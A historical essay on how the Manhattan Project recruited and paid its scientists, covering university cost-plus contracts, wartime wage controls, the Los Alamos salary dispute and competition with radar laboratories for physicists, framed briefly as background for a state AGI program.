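# How the Manhattan Project recruited and kept its scientists, and what this implies for a state AGI program

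## The wartime bomb project and the staff it needed

The Manhattan Project was the secret program in which the United States, with British and Canadian help, built the first atomic bombs. It came under Army control in 1942, set off its first nuclear explosion in July 1945 and passed to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, at the start of 1947. It cost about two billion dollars, more than four-fifths of which went into factories. Most of the workforce went there too, and for nearly all of these workers the government's problem was the usual wartime one of finding enough people. But scientists and the technicians who worked beside them were scarce, other war laboratories wanted them too, and the project could not do without them.

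The physics of the bomb explains why the project needed both groups. Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the split releases a lot of energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. A bomb needs a very fast chain reaction, but only about one in 140 atoms of natural uranium is uranium-235, the lighter kind that can sustain one. One way to get bomb material is enrichment, which separates the light atoms from the heavy ones until the metal is mostly uranium-235. The other is to run a slow, controlled chain reaction in a reactor, where some of the heavy atoms absorb neutrons and turn into plutonium, a different element that chemists can extract and that also works in a bomb. Nobody knew in 1942 which route would succeed, so the project took both. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium.

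### From a committee to the Army

Two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, discovered fission in December 1938. In August 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner, both refugees from Europe, drafted a letter of warning to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed. Roosevelt responded that October by setting up a small Advisory Committee on Uranium. The Physics History Network's *The Manhattan Project and predecessor organizations* lists only three initial members: a civilian chairman, Lyman Briggs, and one officer each from the Army and the Navy. In February 1940 the Navy gave Columbia University $6,000 for uranium research, and Szilard and the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi spent most of it on graphite.

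Civilian scientists took charge in June 1940. Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington, became chairman of a new National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), which placed contracts for weapons research. The NDRC absorbed the uranium committee and dropped its two military officers, because the NDRC was explicitly civilian. A year later Roosevelt put Bush at the head of a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which could take on big engineering projects as well as research. James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, took over the NDRC, which became part of the OSRD.

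The uranium work was still moving slowly. British scientists had concluded by July 1941 that a bomb was feasible, but Briggs had locked their report in his safe. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist from the British effort, flew to the United States in August to find out why nobody had responded, and talked to Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley, who had invented the cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. Lawrence passed the news to Conant and to Arthur Compton, a physicist at the University of Chicago who was chairing a review of fission research for the National Academy of Sciences. Roosevelt approved a faster program on 9 October 1941. In January 1942, a month after Pearl Harbor, Bush took the uranium section out of the NDRC and reorganized it around a few strong leaders, including the Nobel laureates Compton, Lawrence and Harold Urey, a Columbia chemist.

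The Army joined the project to build its factories. OSRD approached the Army in March 1942, and in June Roosevelt approved $54 million for Army construction, $31 million for OSRD's research and $5 million in reserve. He preferred the Army to the Navy because of its experience with large construction projects. In August the Corps of Engineers, the Army's construction branch, created the Manhattan District for the job, naming it after its first headquarters in New York. Colonel Leslie Groves, who had just overseen the building of the Pentagon, took command in September and became a brigadier general within the week.

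For some months the scientists worked for OSRD while the Army did the construction. In 1943 OSRD also handed the Army its research on production processes, and Conant and the physicist Richard Tolman stayed on as advisers to Groves. Physicists who had signed up in 1941 to work for a civilian committee of fellow scientists now worked for a general without having changed jobs, and much of the later friction began with this shift to military control.

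### The laboratories and the plants

At Columbia, Fermi and Szilard ran the earliest reactor experiments. After Compton moved reactor research to Chicago, Columbia worked mainly on gaseous diffusion, an enrichment method that forces uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter atoms cross slightly faster. At Berkeley, Lawrence's team worked on electromagnetic separation, which uses magnets to bend a beam of uranium atoms so that the light and heavy ones land in different places.

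Compton set up the Metallurgical Laboratory on the Chicago campus in January 1942, under a name that did not reveal its purpose. Fermi led its physics group and Wigner its theorists. Glenn Seaborg, who had helped isolate plutonium for the first time only a year before, studied its chemistry. On 2 December 1942 Fermi's reactor produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

The project built its factories where electric power was available and few people lived. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, housed the enrichment plants and a pilot reactor for making plutonium. Hanford, on the Columbia River in Washington State, had the full-scale reactors, which the chemical company DuPont built and ran. Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of Kodak, ran Oak Ridge's electromagnetic plant, and Union Carbide ran its diffusion plant.

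J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist at Berkeley, took over the bomb calculations in June 1942. In November he and Groves chose a boys' school on a mesa in New Mexico as the site of a laboratory to design the bomb. The University of California ran the laboratory under contract. Oppenheimer had little experience of administration and no Nobel Prize, and several of his seniors doubted that he could manage people more eminent than himself. The project's Nobel laureates were already running other parts of it. He and his first staff arrived at Los Alamos in March 1943.

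Staff often moved between these sites. In 1943, Chicago's scientists began moving to Oak Ridge, Hanford, Los Alamos and a new reactor site at Argonne, outside the city. Fermi ran Argonne until 1944, then became an associate director at Los Alamos. The later laboratories therefore recruited some of their staff from the earlier ones.

The scientists' work also changed during the project. In 1944 Los Alamos found that plutonium from a reactor would start its chain reaction too early in the simplest kind of bomb, which fires one piece of metal into another like a shell from a gun. The alternative was implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. In August Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around implosion. The Physics History Network lists four divisions before the change and seven after it, with some fifty groups among the seven. Several of the new groups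 did work that few university physicists had done before, such as casting explosives and building detonators. The laboratory tested the implosion bomb less than a year later, on 16 July 1945. The United States dropped its two bombs on Japan on 6 and 9 August.

### The kinds of staff

The Army officials who compiled the Manhattan District's own personnel history wrote that its recruits ranged "from common laborers to Nobel Prize winners".

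Construction workers were by far the largest group, numbering about 90,000 at their peak in April 1944, with 46,600 of them at Oak Ridge. Hanford's construction camp housed 50,000 people at its height (Department of Energy, 2026). Building-trades unions supplied most of the skilled craftsmen, and paid recruiters traveled the country to find laborers.

Plant operators took over as the builders finished, and many were trainees found on the same recruiters' rounds. Tennessee Eastman's workforce at Oak Ridge reached 22,500 in August 1945. Hardly any of these people knew what they were making. The Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight* on why people joined describes only project officials and top scientists as knowing the aim. Recruiters could therefore offer operators wages and appeal to their patriotism but tell them nothing about the bomb, while scientists recruiting senior colleagues could sometimes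 tell them a great deal.

Technicians and machinists built and ran the apparatus, and the Manhattan Project never had enough of them. Late in 1944 one of its projects needed 190 more machinists and toolmakers, and special teams of an Army officer, a recruiter and a security agent took a month to find them. That summer the District had needed 2,500 extra electricians. The Army also searched its own ranks. In May 1943 it formed the Special Engineer Detachment, a unit of enlisted men with scientific or technical training, with an initial allowance of 334. By the time of Hiroshima the District had individually selected more than 3,600 scientific and technical soldiers. Los Alamos had over 1,800 men of the Detachment by 1945 and Oak Ridge had 1,176 at its peak, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of Manhattan Project Records for Veteran Health and Exposure Assessments* (2025).

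Junior scientists were graduate students and recent graduates, mostly of draft age, such as Harold Agnew, a research assistant in Fermi's group at Chicago. The line between junior scientists and technicians was never sharp, and some young physicists served in uniform. Marvin Goldberger, later the president of Caltech, served at Chicago as a soldier in the Detachment from 1943 to 1945. The 3,600 soldiers therefore include some people a university would have called physicists.

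Senior scientists led the laboratories, their divisions and most of their research groups. Nobody seems to have counted them, but organization lists show roughly how many there were. The Physics History Network's list for Chicago in 1942 has some forty names, including procurement and property officers. With the fifty or so group leaders at Los Alamos and an allowance for Berkeley and Columbia, the people whose refusal could have badly hurt the project probably numbered in the low hundreds. They were not all old or famous. Richard Feynman was 25 when he became a group leader in Los Alamos's theoretical division.

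### How many in all

The Manhattan District's historians printed a monthly count of contractors' employees from April 1944. These are some of its rows.

| Month | Construction | Plant operation and research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1944 | 87,732 | 33,907 | 121,639 |
| June 1944 | 84,547 | 40,763 | 125,310 |
| December 1944 | 46,726 | 61,449 | 108,175 |
| May 1945 | 34,815 | 68,928 | 103,743 |
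| August 1945 | 25,903 | 62,490 | 88,393 |
| December 1945 | 8,153 | 46,564 | 54,717 |
| December 1946 | 3,003 | 38,057 | 41,060 |

The project's workforce peaked in June 1944. Published totals range from 120,000 to 600,000, and most of them are compatible because the lower figures are for people at work in the busiest month and the higher ones are for everyone who ever worked on the project. Science News' *Manhattan Project gets into gear* gives more than 120,000 people at the peak and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives approximately 130,000, while the National Park Service says over 500,000 people took part.

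The gap is so wide because people kept leaving. Hanford's construction force turned over at 20 percent a month in the spring of 1944, and Tennessee Eastman's operators at 6.6 percent a month early in 1945. Using the District's charts, Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, counts about 610,000 hires and over 560,000 departures up to the end of 1946 (*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, 2013). He estimates 485,000 hires up to the bombings, but this figure is rough because he applies a single replacement rate of about 17 percent a month to the whole project. The number of individuals must be lower still, since some were surely hired more than once.

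The sources also differ in whom they count. The District's table leaves out soldiers and, apparently, the staff of fixed-price suppliers. The National Academies put the military contingent at about 5,600 in 1945. Adding that to the contractors' peak gives roughly 130,000, which may be how some writers reach that number, though the two peaks fell in different years. The National Academies' committee calls those soldiers about 1 percent of the workforce, but it divides the number serving at one time by everyone who worked on the project over five years. The soldiers were about 5 percent of the people at work in May 1945.

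The table has no separate column for scientists and combines research with plant operation. The best guide is Los Alamos, where Wellerstein estimates from the District's chart that the contractor employed "a couple thousand people at most", including secretaries. If Chicago, Berkeley and Columbia had each employed as many, the four laboratories together would still have made up only 6 or 7 percent of the workforce at its peak, and their scientists a good deal less. Yet the Manhattan District's historians thought chemists, physicists and laboratory technicians were as hard to find as the far larger numbers of workers with more common skills. The builders of Hanford could survive high turnover by hiring again, but it would have been ruinous in a group of theorists.

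The project is the best-known case of a government gathering scarce scientists into one secret program, so it now comes up in debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Anyone who proposes that a state build AGI the same way has to explain how it would recruit the few people who know how to build it, most of whom already have employers.

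## University contracts and pay

The scientists the bomb project wanted already had employers, and the government seldom asked them to leave a university for the civil service. A physicist who joined in 1943 usually became or remained a university employee. The government set the project's goal and covered its costs, but a university issued his paychecks.

### How the contract worked

A university signed a contract to do a piece of research for a federal agency, which was OSRD until the Army took over. The government repaid salaries and materials and added an allowance for general expenses such as buildings and bookkeeping. The historians of the Manhattan District call these "cost-plus-overhead" contracts. Many of the companies that built and ran the factories had contracts that instead paid their costs plus a fixed fee.

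The university with the contract then hired the scientists. Its own professors could move to the new work. Professors from elsewhere took leave from their universities and went on its payroll. Some people did this twice. Hans Bethe and Robert Bacher, both Cornell physicists, were working on radar at a wartime laboratory run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when they agreed to go to Los Alamos.

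Universities kept scientists' old jobs open while they were on leave, so the Army did not have to promise anyone a career. For example, Hughes, a physicist who chaired his department at Washington University in St. Louis, became personnel director at Los Alamos in June 1943 and returned to his old position about a year later.

The university paid its project staff every month and claimed the money back. An Army contracting officer decided which payments the government would repay. If the university gave a raise without his approval, it risked having to fund it itself, so in practice he had a veto over the scientists' pay, although he did not employ them.

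### California's contract for Los Alamos

Chicago and Berkeley ran project laboratories beside their own departments. Los Alamos was a new laboratory on an Army post, and the University of California managed its money from another state. The Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Manhattan District History, Nonscientific Aspects of Los Alamos Project Y* (1973) reports that the Army had already picked the University as operating contractor by the time it appointed the post's first commanding officer. Edith Truslow, who wrote the history and served at Los Alamos as an Army officer, warns that the written record of those months is thin because people made many early agreements orally for secrecy and destroyed some of the papers.

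The University started work under a letter of intent from OSRD, effective 1 January 1943, which let it hire and buy before there was a full contract. Oppenheimer and his first staff reached New Mexico five weeks before the formal contract, number W-7405-ENG-36, took effect on 20 April. By then the Manhattan District had replaced OSRD as the other party. The District made the contract retroactive to 1 January, which covered what the University had already spent. With later amendments, the contract remained the legal basis of the Laboratory through the war (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, *Manhattan District History, Project Y, the Los Alamos Project*, 1961).

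In February 1943 the University appointed a business manager, J. A. D. Muncy, to work at the site. That month its representatives also met Oppenheimer, other scientists and the Army to settle who would buy the Laboratory's equipment. The University insisted that its own staff handle all purchasing and payment, subject only to general supervision by the contracting officer. The Army agreed but would not let those staff visit Los Alamos or learn what the Laboratory did, because someone who saw every order might work out what it was making and how far it had got.

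The University therefore opened a separate purchasing office in Los Angeles, which began work on 16 March, and added branches in New York and Chicago in April. The three offices employed about 300 people at their peak. They bought an average of about 6,000 items a month for about $400,000, and in May 1945 they bought more than 10,000 items for over $1 million. Suppliers shipped to warehouses in Los Angeles and Chicago, where workers removed the original labels and sent the goods on.

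This kept the secret but made buying harder. A New York manufacturer's question about an order went from the New York office to Los Angeles, then to the procurement office at Los Alamos, and then to the scientist, and the answer went back by the same route. Buyers who knew nothing of the work also could not tell which details of a specification mattered. When a manufacturer offered a wartime plastic substitute for a metal part, a buyer might well accept it, although the scientist cared about the metal and not about the size or shape. Scientists complained to Oppenheimer from time to time that the buyers were inexperienced. The University replied that the secrecy rules caused most of the trouble, and Hawkins and colleagues think the University was largely right.

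### What the University knew

The University of California's officers knew little about the laboratory they were running. Security rules kept them out of discussions of technical and administrative policy and limited them almost entirely to legal and contractual business. The University had virtually no representative at the site on policy questions. The Army kept the University's role as contractor secret until September 1945.

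Robert Gordon Sproul, the University's president, knew that he had taken on secret weapons research. According to *History's Coils*, Pelfrey's (2018) account of the University's weapons laboratories, he meant from the outset to end it when the war ended. In 1946 he said that he would be very happy to be rid of "bomb making, plutonium, and New Mexico", but the contract continued. His intention to end the work does not show how much he knew in 1943 about the weapon itself. The University supplied a payroll, a purchasing staff and a legal employer, while Oppenheimer and the Army ran the Laboratory.

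This arrangement was attractive to scientists because their contracts were with a university and the director and group leaders they dealt with every day were scientists themselves. But when something went wrong with a scientist's pay, the university that might have argued for him was far away and did not know what he did.

### Benefits on a secret payroll

Because the Los Alamos staff were legally University employees, they had to contribute to California's pension system for state employees after six months, though they lived and worked in New Mexico. Their other financial arrangements were designed to prevent a list of their names from existing outside the Laboratory. Scientists could not have accounts at the bank in Santa Fe, so the Los Angeles office mailed their salary checks to banks elsewhere. On New Mexico income tax returns, they used numbers assigned by the business office instead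 of their names. Muncy kept the Laboratory's local cash in an account under his own name. It became the bank's second-largest account, and charities wrote to him suggesting large gifts.

Insurance was harder to arrange because secrecy prevented the staff from taking out new life insurance, and some of them did work that no ordinary insurer would have wanted to cover. OSRD initially provided a policy covering injury, illness and death. In September 1943 the Manhattan District replaced it with one that also covered extra-hazardous work. Radiation remained a worry because an injury might not appear for 10 or 15 years. The government eventually deposited $1 million with the University, which could, with the government's consent, pay up to $10,000 for injuries from hazards that officials had listed in a secret letter. Hawkins and colleagues call this a partial solution and say that the insurance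 problem as a whole was never adequately solved.

The Laboratory also had a patent office under an Army major, Ralph Carlisle Smith. Staff received patent notebooks for their work and had to return them when they left.

### Wage controls and the academic year

Federal anti-inflation rules limited what any contractor could pay. Congress passed an act to stabilize wages, salaries and prices on 2 October 1942, and Roosevelt issued an executive order to enforce it the next day. Officials then tried to hold pay at its 2 October level. The National War Labor Board controlled all wages and most salaries below $5,000 a year, and the Commissioner of Internal Revenue controlled other salaries. Both delegated their authority over Army cost-plus contracts to a War Department wage agency. When officials allowed increases, they usually kept them within the "Little Steel" formula, which permitted rates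 up to 15 percent above those of January 1941.

Within these limits, the District let each contractor follow its customary pay practices. For some small research contracts, the District accepted the university's statement that it was paying people as before. The universities of California and Chicago, which had whole laboratories devoted to the project, needed the wage agency's approval for new job classes and extras such as shift premiums.

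Professors' salaries normally covered only nine or ten months of work, but the project needed them for all twelve. Los Alamos applied a principle that its administrators called "no loss, no gain," under which newcomers kept their previous rate of pay and a professor on a ten-month salary received twelve-tenths of it. A professor who had earned $4,000 for ten months at a university would have received $4,800 for a year at Los Alamos. His annual pay would have risen by 20 percent, but his pay for each month of work would have stayed at $400. This is probably why wage officials could accept such increases while they were trying to hold wages steady.

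In return, professors gave up academic freedom, book royalties, lecture fees and prestige, and worked long hours, according to the District's historians. The historians also judge that university staff "probably" had the largest salary increases on the project. The extra months must account for much of that, since universities had traditionally paid little and the increases started from a low base.

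Los Alamos paid many of its younger scientists on a second standard, the OSRD scale, which set salaries by a person's degrees and the years since receiving them. The scale was easy to apply to strangers, and laboratories could not use it to outbid one another. But it ignored the work a person did, so two chemists who had finished their doctorates in the same year earned the same even if one of them was running a group.

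### A year without promotions at Los Alamos

The District's policy of following customary practice suited companies such as DuPont, which had long-established pay schedules. Los Alamos had no customary practice to follow because it was a new laboratory whose staff came from dozens of employers, and the University of California was too remote to supply a working policy.

The pay system caused problems immediately. Men from industry had earned more than men from universities, and "no loss, no gain" preserved the difference even when they worked side by side. The Laboratory had to pay technicians without degrees the going rate, and because their skills were scarce, they often earned more than the young scientists who ranked above them. The Laboratory had also promised raises for merit and length of service but had no procedure for granting them.

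Hughes's first big task as personnel director was to write a salary plan, and in June 1943 he proposed a scale for each class of employee and a schedule of increases. The plan had no provision for raises above $400 a month, so anyone at that level was virtually frozen there. The Laboratory sent the proposal to the District and the University, which postponed a decision. It tried again in October and in December, when it learned that changes in national policy required formal amendments. The plan was approved on 2 February 1944, after a conference at Los Alamos in January.

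The Laboratory had by then gone about a year without a system of promotion. The younger scientists on the OSRD scale suffered most. Their scale provided for a raise every year, but the contracting officer, Lieutenant Colonel S. L. Stewart, refused to approve any until the Laboratory had an approved policy. Stewart worked in Los Angeles, where the purchasing office needed him, and knew only generally about the Laboratory's problems.

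C. D. Shane, who came from Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley, replaced Hughes in the summer of 1944. He took the job on the understanding that Stewart would stop vetoing individual decisions unless they broke federal salary rules, which Stewart agreed to in July. Shane also hired a salary expert from Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory. Even so, the two sides did not reach a final agreement on salary policy until the war ended.

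Hawkins and colleagues call salary policy the Laboratory's greatest single personnel difficulty. This is an insider's judgment, since Hawkins, who wrote the wartime part of the history, had worked under Shane, and the history gives Stewart's side less room. The delay did not stop people from coming, and the Laboratory's working population doubled about every nine months during its growth. The delay's main effect seems to have been resentment among junior scientists who were already there and could not easily leave under wartime controls.

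The District wanted group leaders at Los Alamos to certify attendance by the day and half-day, but the Laboratory's administrators refused. Scientists often worked well beyond the official 48-hour week and the contract did not allow overtime payments, so the administrators thought it unfair to dock their pay for absences. Until September 1945, each member of the scientific staff reported his own absences once a month.

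### Scientists, machinists and managers

The table compares a Los Alamos scientist's pay of $400 a month with wages and salaries elsewhere in the project. Pay for hourly workers is based on an assumed 48-hour week all year, with time and a half after 40 hours.

| Position | Rate | Approximate pay for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Construction laborer, Oak Ridge, late 1942 | $0.50 an hour | $1,350 |
| Construction laborer, Hanford, 1943 | $1.00 an hour | $2,700 |
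| Construction machinist, Hanford | $1.50 an hour | $4,050 |
| Los Alamos scientist at the level where raises stopped | $400 a month | $4,800 |
| Industrial specialists and managers who needed special approval | salary | $9,000 to $26,500 |

The machinist's rate comes from a federal wage schedule whose figures match those at Hanford, where isolation pushed wages up. Los Alamos paid technicians whatever the market required, so its machinists may have earned more or less than this. Still, the young scientists' complaint is easy to understand, since any of them on less than about $340 a month earned less than a Hanford machinist. Overtime widened the gap. If both worked 60 hours a week, the machinist would have earned $105 a week before tax and a scientist on $400 a month about $92.

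Salaries in industry went far higher. The District required special approval before a contractor could recover a salary above $9,000 a year from the government. In October 1943 the Under Secretary of War authorized the Chief of Engineers to approve salaries of up to $25,000, and three days later the Chief's office passed the authority to the District Engineer, who ran the District day to day under Groves. The District's historians count about 150 approvals between $9,000 and $26,500. They say contractors needed these salaries to get process engineers, industrial specialists and managers for the plants. They count about a dozen more cases, of up to $17,500, in which construction firms lent head-office specialists part-time and recovered a share of their usual salaries.

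These approvals went mostly to the companies, and there is no evidence that many were for professors. A manager on $26,500 a year earned more than five times as much as a Los Alamos scientist at the limit of $400 a month. The government accepted the difference because it was paying each group roughly what its members could earn in their usual jobs. University salaries were low in 1942, so the project paid academic scientists low salaries too.

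The District's historians admit that scientists in many cases demanded higher salaries than the District thought justified, and that it met the demands "because the project could not succeed without their services". Their volume leaves out Los Alamos, so this applies to scientists at places such as Chicago, Columbia and Berkeley, where the historians also report that the District tried to keep raises to a minimum. The Army said nothing comparable about its laborers. When the laborers' union at Oak Ridge asked for a raise in 1944, the War Department opposed any further increase, although it admitted that laborers were acutely scarce. A federal wage board overruled it and granted a raise of five cents an hour.

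### The Loomis committee

When the war ended, the District cut the working week from 48 hours to 40 and raised rates by 10 percent. Hourly workers earned less each week because they lost their overtime pay, but salaried scientists had never received overtime. Another 5 percent raise followed early in 1946. Scientists in the District's laboratories still complained about their salaries and working conditions, and the District set up a committee in response.

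Wheeler Loomis, a physicist at the University of Illinois, led the committee. The other members were Joyce Stearns of Washington University in St. Louis, John Tate of the University of Minnesota, Robert Underhill of the University of California and William Harrell, the business manager of the University of Chicago. California and Chicago had the largest research contracts. In its report of 19 March 1946, the committee recommended higher salaries and more liberal employment policies.

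The District studied the report for three months and on 18 June adopted recommendations based on it. Scientists who had asked for more money got an increase, but the District then used the recommendations as the ceiling for later raises, a limit that a mostly academic committee had proposed. That autumn the District used the report as a guide in setting employment policies for Brookhaven, a new laboratory on Long Island that a group of universities was to run.

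A pay ceiling had become more useful because the laboratories were now recruiting from one another. Wartime controls on changing jobs had limited this, and once they ended, laboratories commonly complained of poaching. The District's personnel staff wanted similar pay at all the atomic laboratories to reduce the bidding and make it easier to exchange people. But they recognized that uniform pay would override the established policies of the universities and companies that ran the laboratories, which the wartime system had been based on following.

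The rules the District prepared for the Atomic Energy Commission at the end of 1946 did not resolve this tension. Where project staff made up less than half of a contractor's employees at a site, the contractor's own pay policies would still apply. Where they made up half or more, the Commission would look first at the contractor's home policies and otherwise at local practice. In every case, the two sides would negotiate pay rates and employment policies before work started and write them into an appendix to the contract. The University of California and the Army had not done this at Los Alamos in 1943.

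## Competition among wartime laboratories for physicists

Federal pay rules limited how far laboratories could outbid one another for physicists. Most American physicists already had war jobs by the time Groves took command of the Manhattan Project in September 1942, so the project had to persuade other military laboratories to give up some of the people it wanted.

### How many physicists there were

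A firm count of American physicists around 1940 is hard to find, partly because it depends on whether graduate students, college teachers and industrial researchers are included. But in spring 1942, Time's *Science Hush-Hushed* reported that nearly three in four physicists were working on military problems, up from one in four a year earlier. Henry Barton, the director of the American Institute of Physics, said that war work needed another 1,500 to 2,000 physicists each year and that universities were producing no more than 500.

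About half of all physicists moved into war work within a year. If that movement was close to the yearly need Barton described, the United States had 3,000 to 4,000 physicists. The estimate is crude, and the true number was lower if laboratories were filling only part of their demand. By the same arithmetic, only about 1,000 physicists were still outside military work in the spring of 1942, and probably fewer by the end of the year.

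Many of those who remained were teaching, and recruiting them would have reduced the supply of new physicists. Many members of the American Association of Physics Teachers, including several officers, had already left their posts to work full-time for the government or in war laboratories, according to the association's history of the period. Officials had foreseen the shortage more than six months before Pearl Harbor, when Science News published *Officials Foresee Serious Shortage of Physicists* (1941). Its *Shortage of Physicists a National Emergency* (1942) followed just over a year later.

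### Radar and the other employers

The bomb project's chief rival for physicists was the MIT Radiation Laboratory, which developed radar and opened in the autumn of 1940, more than two years before Los Alamos. The British physicists Boot and Randall had invented the magnetron, a much better generator of the very short radio waves needed to detect aircraft. Alfred Loomis, a wealthy patron of Lawrence's research who headed the NDRC's microwave committee, brought Lawrence into the radar effort, and they decided to concentrate American talent in one new laboratory at MIT. (Alfred Loomis was not the Wheeler Loomis who led the pay committee in 1946.)

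*The University of California and the Mobilization of Science for National Defense* (Seidel 1992) describes how Lawrence recruited for the radar laboratory through his contacts among the builders of particle accelerators. Lee DuBridge, who headed the cyclotron project at the University of Rochester, agreed to become director. Edwin McMillan and Luis Alvarez came from Lawrence's own staff, and cyclotron builders from many other universities joined them. Their skills suited radar because a cyclotron runs on powerful radio waves. But they were also nuclear physicists, the kind of people the bomb project would soon need. By 1945 the laboratory had nearly 4,000 employees, though many were not scientists.

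Other weapons needed physicists too. Merle Tuve, a nuclear physicist at the Carnegie Institution, led work on the proximity fuze, a tiny radio set that explodes a shell near its target. The University of California's laboratory in San Diego, which employed about 600 people, studied underwater sound for the Navy. By the spring of 1942, General Electric's laboratories were working entirely on the war, and many other companies had suspended their peacetime research.

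To outsiders, nuclear physics seemed to have lost this competition completely. *Time* reported that exploration of the atom had stopped. In the same article, Edward Condon, a physicist at Westinghouse, said that the only cyclotrons still running were making radioactive materials for medical research. Later that year, Oppenheimer reminded Compton that three cyclotrons were being used for bomb physics.

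### Requests between laboratory heads

Senior physicists usually changed jobs because one laboratory head asked another for them. McMillan, for example, had not been at MIT long when Lawrence moved him to San Diego to help run the underwater sound laboratory. On 14 September 1942 Compton cabled to ask him to come to Chicago, where Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and others were to plan a bomb laboratory. Compton also wrote to John Tate, vice chairman of the OSRD division McMillan was working for, saying that McMillan was "urgently needed to take charge of an important division of our project". Los Alamos became McMillan's third war laboratory in little more than two years.

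Conant was well placed to make such requests, since he advised Groves and oversaw the NDRC contracts that paid for much of the rival research. Hawkins and colleagues say that Los Alamos obtained a number of individuals and groups partly through Conant's help, but they do not say whether he pressed laboratories or simply asked. He had reason to be careful, since he was responsible for radar as well as the bomb.

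The list of Los Alamos's first scientists suggests that Conant's influence had limits, because the new laboratory mostly gathered people already in the bomb project and took only a few from its rivals. Only Bethe and Bacher came from the MIT Radiation Laboratory, while their colleague I. I. Rabi stayed there and served Los Alamos as a consultant. Most of the others had already been working on fission in groups at Berkeley, Chicago, Princeton, Minnesota, Wisconsin, Stanford and Purdue. Some came from elsewhere, including the Army's ballistics laboratory at Aberdeen and the Bureau of Standards.

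### What an employer could refuse

In early 1943 an employer could refuse to release a physicist whom Los Alamos wanted. Hawkins and colleagues write that many people were willing to join Los Alamos but had other commitments they could not break. The University of Illinois refused for months to release Donald Kerst, who was perfecting the betatron, an accelerator that produces very penetrating X-rays. Los Alamos wanted the machine to photograph the inside of explosions. Seidel reports that the university's president released Kerst in August 1943, and that Kerst then took a betatron with him to New Mexico.

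The War Manpower Commission, the federal agency that directed workers to war jobs, let employers withhold a certificate from anyone who left essential work, which technically barred that person from a new job for 60 days. On 21 October 1943 it authorized its regional directors to certify certain workers as available to the Manhattan District even if their employers protested. The District's historians say that large chemical companies often released key people on request. When a company refused, the District sometimes got the Commission to overrule it by insisting that the employee would contribute more to the war on the District's project.

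The historians' examples come from industry, and there is no sign that the District ever used this power to take a physicist from radar work. By October 1943 Los Alamos had also been running for half a year and had most of its senior scientists. The certificate allowed a person to change jobs, but he could still refuse the new one.

### The National Roster and younger scientists

Junior scientists were harder to recruit than senior ones. Los Alamos needed only a few senior people, who were usually friends or former colleagues of someone already there and were often eager to come. But it needed many recent graduates whom nobody on the staff had met, and security rules prevented it from sending recruiters to universities.

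In November 1943 the Laboratory found two people to recruit for it. Samuel Arnold, a dean at Brown University, became its Washington liaison on personnel and stayed in that role until the end of the project. M. H. Trytten agreed to spend part of his time visiting universities and hiring young scientists for Los Alamos, which he did for several months. He worked for the National Roster of Scientific and Specialized Personnel, a federal register begun in 1940 to locate people with scarce training. The Roster was part of the War Manpower Commission by 1942, and its second bulletin, the Commission's *Personnel situation in physics* (1942), covered only physicists.

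The Army also consulted the Roster when it looked for soldiers with scientific training. But nobody on the Roster had to take a job with the project. It seems to have mattered much less in recruiting senior scientists, whom laboratory heads already knew by name.

### Competition inside the project

The project's own laboratories also competed for people, but its leaders could settle this competition by closing a line of work. Robert Wilson's group at Princeton had been developing an electromagnetic method of separating uranium. Early in 1943 Lawrence canceled that work in favor of the method his Berkeley laboratory was developing, and recommended that Oppenheimer have "right of way" in recruiting the Princeton scientists. Wilson later described his group as "a research team without a problem", and its members signed up for Los Alamos together.

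The biggest transfers came late in 1944, after Los Alamos had reorganized to build the implosion bomb. Abandoning the plutonium gun freed some chemists and physicists, but the Laboratory needed many more. Shane, Bacher and E. A. Long, who ran the machine shops, recruited at the District's other sites and brought back a considerable group of civilian scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge, and technically trained soldiers from Oak Ridge and the project's laboratory in New York. In November Samuel Allison, a former director of the Metallurgical Laboratory, arrived and took over the committee that scheduled experiments.

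*Taking Care of Business*, a chapter of a general history of the project, instead credits Conant with having "shipped as many scientists as could be spared" from Chicago and Oak Ridge. Hawkins and colleagues do not mention him in connection with these transfers. The accounts are compatible if Conant persuaded the other sites to release people and the Los Alamos recruiters chose whom to take. Their task was easier than in 1943 because Groves now had authority over both the laboratory losing people and the one gaining them, and because Chicago had finished much of its reactor design.

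Housing limited how many people Los Alamos could take, so Oppenheimer also looked for scientists who could work elsewhere. A rocket group at the California Institute of Technology had nearly finished its research by the fall of 1944, and it had experience designing weapons, its own test ranges and its own purchasing staff. In November Oppenheimer approached its head, C. C. Lauritsen, and after discussions with Bush, Conant and Groves, the group agreed to take on part of the bomb work from California. It developed detonators, fuzes and explosive components and ran drop tests with dummy bombs.

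### Technicians, administrators and machinists

Hawkins and colleagues write that Los Alamos at first had the most difficulty hiring technical and administrative employees. Like scientists, most of these people already had war jobs. But isolation and security restrictions deterred them more than they deterred scientists, whose interest in the work and sense of its importance largely made up for the conditions. Most technicians lacked this motivation because nobody told them what the work was for.

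Administrators were also scarce because large-scale research was so new that there was no profession trained to run it. Los Alamos mostly asked scientists to manage instead of hiring managers who did not understand research. This helped keep the Laboratory united but made it less efficient. In the spring of 1943 a review committee recommended appointing an associate director and an administrative officer, but the Laboratory could not fill either post at the time. Apart from the heads of the business and procurement offices, Oppenheimer had only two administrators, and both had left by the end of July.

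The need for machinists became most urgent after the 1944 reorganization. Los Alamos had planned its two main machine shops for about 70 machinists and toolmakers, but the implosion bomb required several times as many. The District already had the country's highest manpower priority, so federal employment offices sent applicants to it before other employers. This did little to bring in machinists, since most had jobs and were not applying for new ones.

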